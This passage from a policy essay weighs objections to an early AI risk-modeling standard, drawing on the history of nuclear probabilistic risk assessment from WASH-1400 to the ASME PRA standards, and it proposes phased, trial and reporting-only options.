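An early standard might also be hard to correct. Jackson and colleagues warn that analysts find it difficult to revisit the basic structure of a risk model once they have chosen it. A LessWrong post by Jan and Charbel notes that signatories to the EU Code must use "state of the art" methods, so if outside researchers improve on current practice, companies should in theory have to follow them. Jan and Charbel see this as a reason to do the research quickly, although they think today's methods have severe flaws. But the same requirement could entrench a flawed method that was published first. A standard can reduce this danger by specifying results and leaving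 the method open. Whether a standard would favor large firms, a related complaint, depends mostly on who writes it and how much it costs to meet the lowest category.

The main reply to the worry about false authority is that people can audit explicit numbers. A reviewer who sees "30% of criminals take over an account" can ask for the evidence, recalculate with 20%, and check whether the conclusion changes. The reviewer can't do this with a rating of "moderate risk". This reply works only if reviewers have access to the inputs and time to examine them.

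Developers are also making decisions now, often on weaker grounds than a Category I analysis would provide. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help across a wide range of possible risks. Incident reporting may be one, but this advice doesn't settle whether a developer should publish a model's weights. The developer still has to decide, and an unreliable risk estimate doesn't show that the risk is low.

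The critics' own proposals are compatible with a modest standard. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their process and evidence clearly, so that policymakers can judge whether the justification is good enough. A standard that required documentation would make forecasters do this.

### From the Reactor Safety Study to the first standard

Supporters of AI risk modeling often cite the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen of MIT led the work, which used two reactors to represent the US fleet. The study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Its executive summary compared the danger reactor accidents posed to the public with everyday and natural hazards, and made nuclear power look very safe.

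Critics objected, and the NRC (1979) attributes its decision to set up a review group in July 1977 to letters from Congressman Morris Udall. The group's seven members published their findings in September 1978 in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). Harold Lewis, who chaired the group, summarized the main result in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. The group had no reason to believe that the study had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty.

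The group also found that the study's peer review was defective and that its executive summary described the contents poorly, according to passages quoted by WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group. In January 1979 the NRC disavowed the summary and said it did not consider the overall risk estimate reliable. But the NRC (1979) still supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in its decisions, and gave its staff more detailed instructions on how to use the results.

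Ten weeks later, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. The *Reactor Safety Study* had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. So the study was useful for identifying where the risk came from, even though its estimate of the total risk was unreliable.

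The study's explicit figures also let reviewers argue about specific errors. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12 and its error bars too narrow by a factor of 13. Lewis's group hadn't found a bias in either direction, but both reviews found that the study overstated its certainty.

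Over the next two decades, the NRC kept using the method while trying to improve it. When it updated the study for five plants, it considered the new work's credibility so important that it set up a special committee in June 1989 to review the draft. By then it had also asked every US plant owner to search for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and almost all of them used a PRA to do it. In the late 1990s, groups of plant owners began reviewing and grading each other's PRAs. When ASME published its first PRA standard in 2002, every US plant already had a risk model that the standard could help improve.

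In 2003, the NRC's commissioners approved a phased plan for PRA quality instead of demanding a complete, state-of-the-art PRA from everyone at once. Staff would first judge each PRA by what the owner's request needed. Once the NRC had endorsed a standard for a hazard, the parts of the PRA that mattered to the request would have to meet it. Later, one PRA would be good enough for all the usual requests. The NRC left the final phase, a full-scope PRA using the best available methods, for later.

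This history supports quantifying risk early more strongly than it supports standardizing early. The standard arrived 27 years after the study. If AI followed the same schedule from December 2025, its first standard would appear in 2052.

### Separate teams and the same system

In the 1980s, the European Commission's research center at Ispra, in Italy, tested how much the results depended on who did the analysis. It ran benchmark exercises in which separate teams analyzed the same problem. In the first, they estimated how often a French reactor's backup water supply would fail when needed. The teams' independent estimates differed by more than a factor of ten. Much of the spread came from differences in how they modeled the system, and the estimates moved closer together once the teams used a common fault tree.

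In a later and more troubling exercise on human error, 15 teams from 11 countries studied the same maintenance tests and the same plant emergency, and their estimates differed by orders of magnitude. Estimates could vary widely even among teams using the same method, or when one team used different methods.

An opponent of an AI standard could argue that if these teams couldn't agree, even with years of experience and a real plant to inspect, AI analysts surely won't. In SaferAI's ransomware study, estimates from human and simulated experts already differed by more than a factor of ten within one team's model.

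The exercises can also support the opposite conclusion, because some of the disagreement came from choices that teams could discuss and align, and a standard helps them do that. But agreement alone would not make the results accurate. If a standard required every AI analyst to assume the same number of attackers, their results would converge even if that number was wrong by a factor of 100.

An AI committee should run such an exercise before it gives any grade legal weight. Several teams could get the same AI model, evaluation results and scenario, and separately estimate the added damage. They could then repeat the estimate with a shared structure, and again with shared inputs. The committee would learn which requirements reduce the spread of the estimates, and whether two Category II analyses agree any better than two Category I analyses.

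### What nuclear analysts could check

Nuclear analysts didn't have enough accidents to validate their totals either. At a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, a fleet of 100 reactors would average one every 200 years. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher, using only its operating record, the fleet would have to run for 600 years (60,000 reactor-years) without a melt.

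Analysts could check the parts, however. If each of the 100 plants tests a pump once a month, the industry gets 1,200 results a year, including about 12 failures if that type of pump fails 1% of the time. The same type may stay in service for decades, so the data remain useful. Analysts still have to combine the parts correctly, but they start from measured rates.

AI analysts have something similar for a few parts of their risk models. They can run thousands of harmful requests through a classifier, plant test cases among the alerts that staff review, and count how often an AI agent breaks a rule in a fixed set of situations. These results go out of date quickly, since a new AI model can differ more from its predecessor than one pump does from the next.

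For other parts, such as the number of people who would attempt a biological attack if AI made it easier, there may never be enough data. Jackson and colleagues report that even in cybersecurity, where attacks are common, damage estimates vary widely between sources, and the usual databases of software flaws don't record whether AI played a role.

Nuclear regulators could also wait because they didn't rely on PRA alone. Plants already had to have backup cooling, containment buildings and large safety margins, whatever the estimated probability of an accident. Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine probabilistic estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They argue that AI should do the same, but that its opacity makes strong guarantees hard to give. AI developers therefore need good risk estimates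 more than nuclear operators did in 1979, and have less protection if the estimates are wrong. That is a reason to start work on a standard soon and to limit what its first edition allows developers to claim.

### Trial, partial and phased standards

A trial-use standard lets people apply a text before the committee commits to it. The two engineering societies issued one for Level 2 analysis, which covers releases of radioactivity. According to the foreword to ASME/ANS's *Severe Accident Progression and Radiological Release (Level 2) PRA Standard* (2024), the trial version, dated 2014, came out in 2015 for a two-year trial. The working group then resolved all the comments and revised the text substantially.

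Some supporting requirements in the trial version had "No Requirement" at Category I, the lowest category. The committee rewrote them to make clear what an analyst must do to meet each category. This revision matters for AI because Category I is supposed to give immature methods a place without overrating them, and it can't do this if an analyst can meet it by doing nothing. Khlaaf's warning about a false sense of safety would then apply to any developer that advertised its Category I analysis. An AI standard should require anyone who cites a grade to name the decision it supports.

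The trial was meant to last two years, but the final text appeared nine years after the trial version. An AI trial text should therefore expire on a fixed date, perhaps after 18 months, unless the committee renews it. The societies also issue "cases", short additions written as a question and a reply, which let users try alternative or additional requirements before the committee adds them to the standard. Cases would suit AI well because a committee could replace an outdated benchmark without reopening the whole text.

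A standard for process and reporting only would require analysts to list their scenarios, sources, assumptions and known gaps, but wouldn't grade the estimates. It would produce the records that a later committee needs, although a carefully documented guess would pass.

A standard that covered only cyber risk at first could set requirements for the estimates, since some cyber outcomes can be observed every year. But partial coverage can mislead. The first edition of ASME's standard could have this effect because it left out fires, which later analyses found were a large share of the risk at many plants. A developer that met a cyber standard would have shown nothing about biological weapons or loss of control, and would have to state this wherever it cited the result.

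These options work better together, introduced in phases like the NRC's. Reporting rules could apply to every risk from the start. Graded requirements for cyber misuse could follow on a trial basis, and regulators could rely on the grades once separate teams had shown that they could get similar results from the same evidence. Other risks would move to graded requirements only when analysts had data to check the main parts of their models. For loss of control, that may take a long time, and until then developers would need bounding assumptions and strong safeguards instead of a central estimate.

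The table rates how strong each objection remains against three kinds of standard. The ratings are judgments.

| Objection | Reporting only, for all risks | Graded, for cyber misuse | Graded, for all frontier risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts can't list the failures | Weak, if they must report gaps | Moderate: new kinds of attack will appear | **Strong**, especially for loss of control |
| No outcomes exist for validation | Weak | Moderate: many incidents, but poor records | **Strong** for rare catastrophes |
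| Numbers gain false authority | Moderate: a documented guess can still impress | Moderate, if every grade names its decision | **Strong**, if developers can claim a single total |
| An early text fixes weak methods | Weak | Moderate, with an expiry date | **Strong** |
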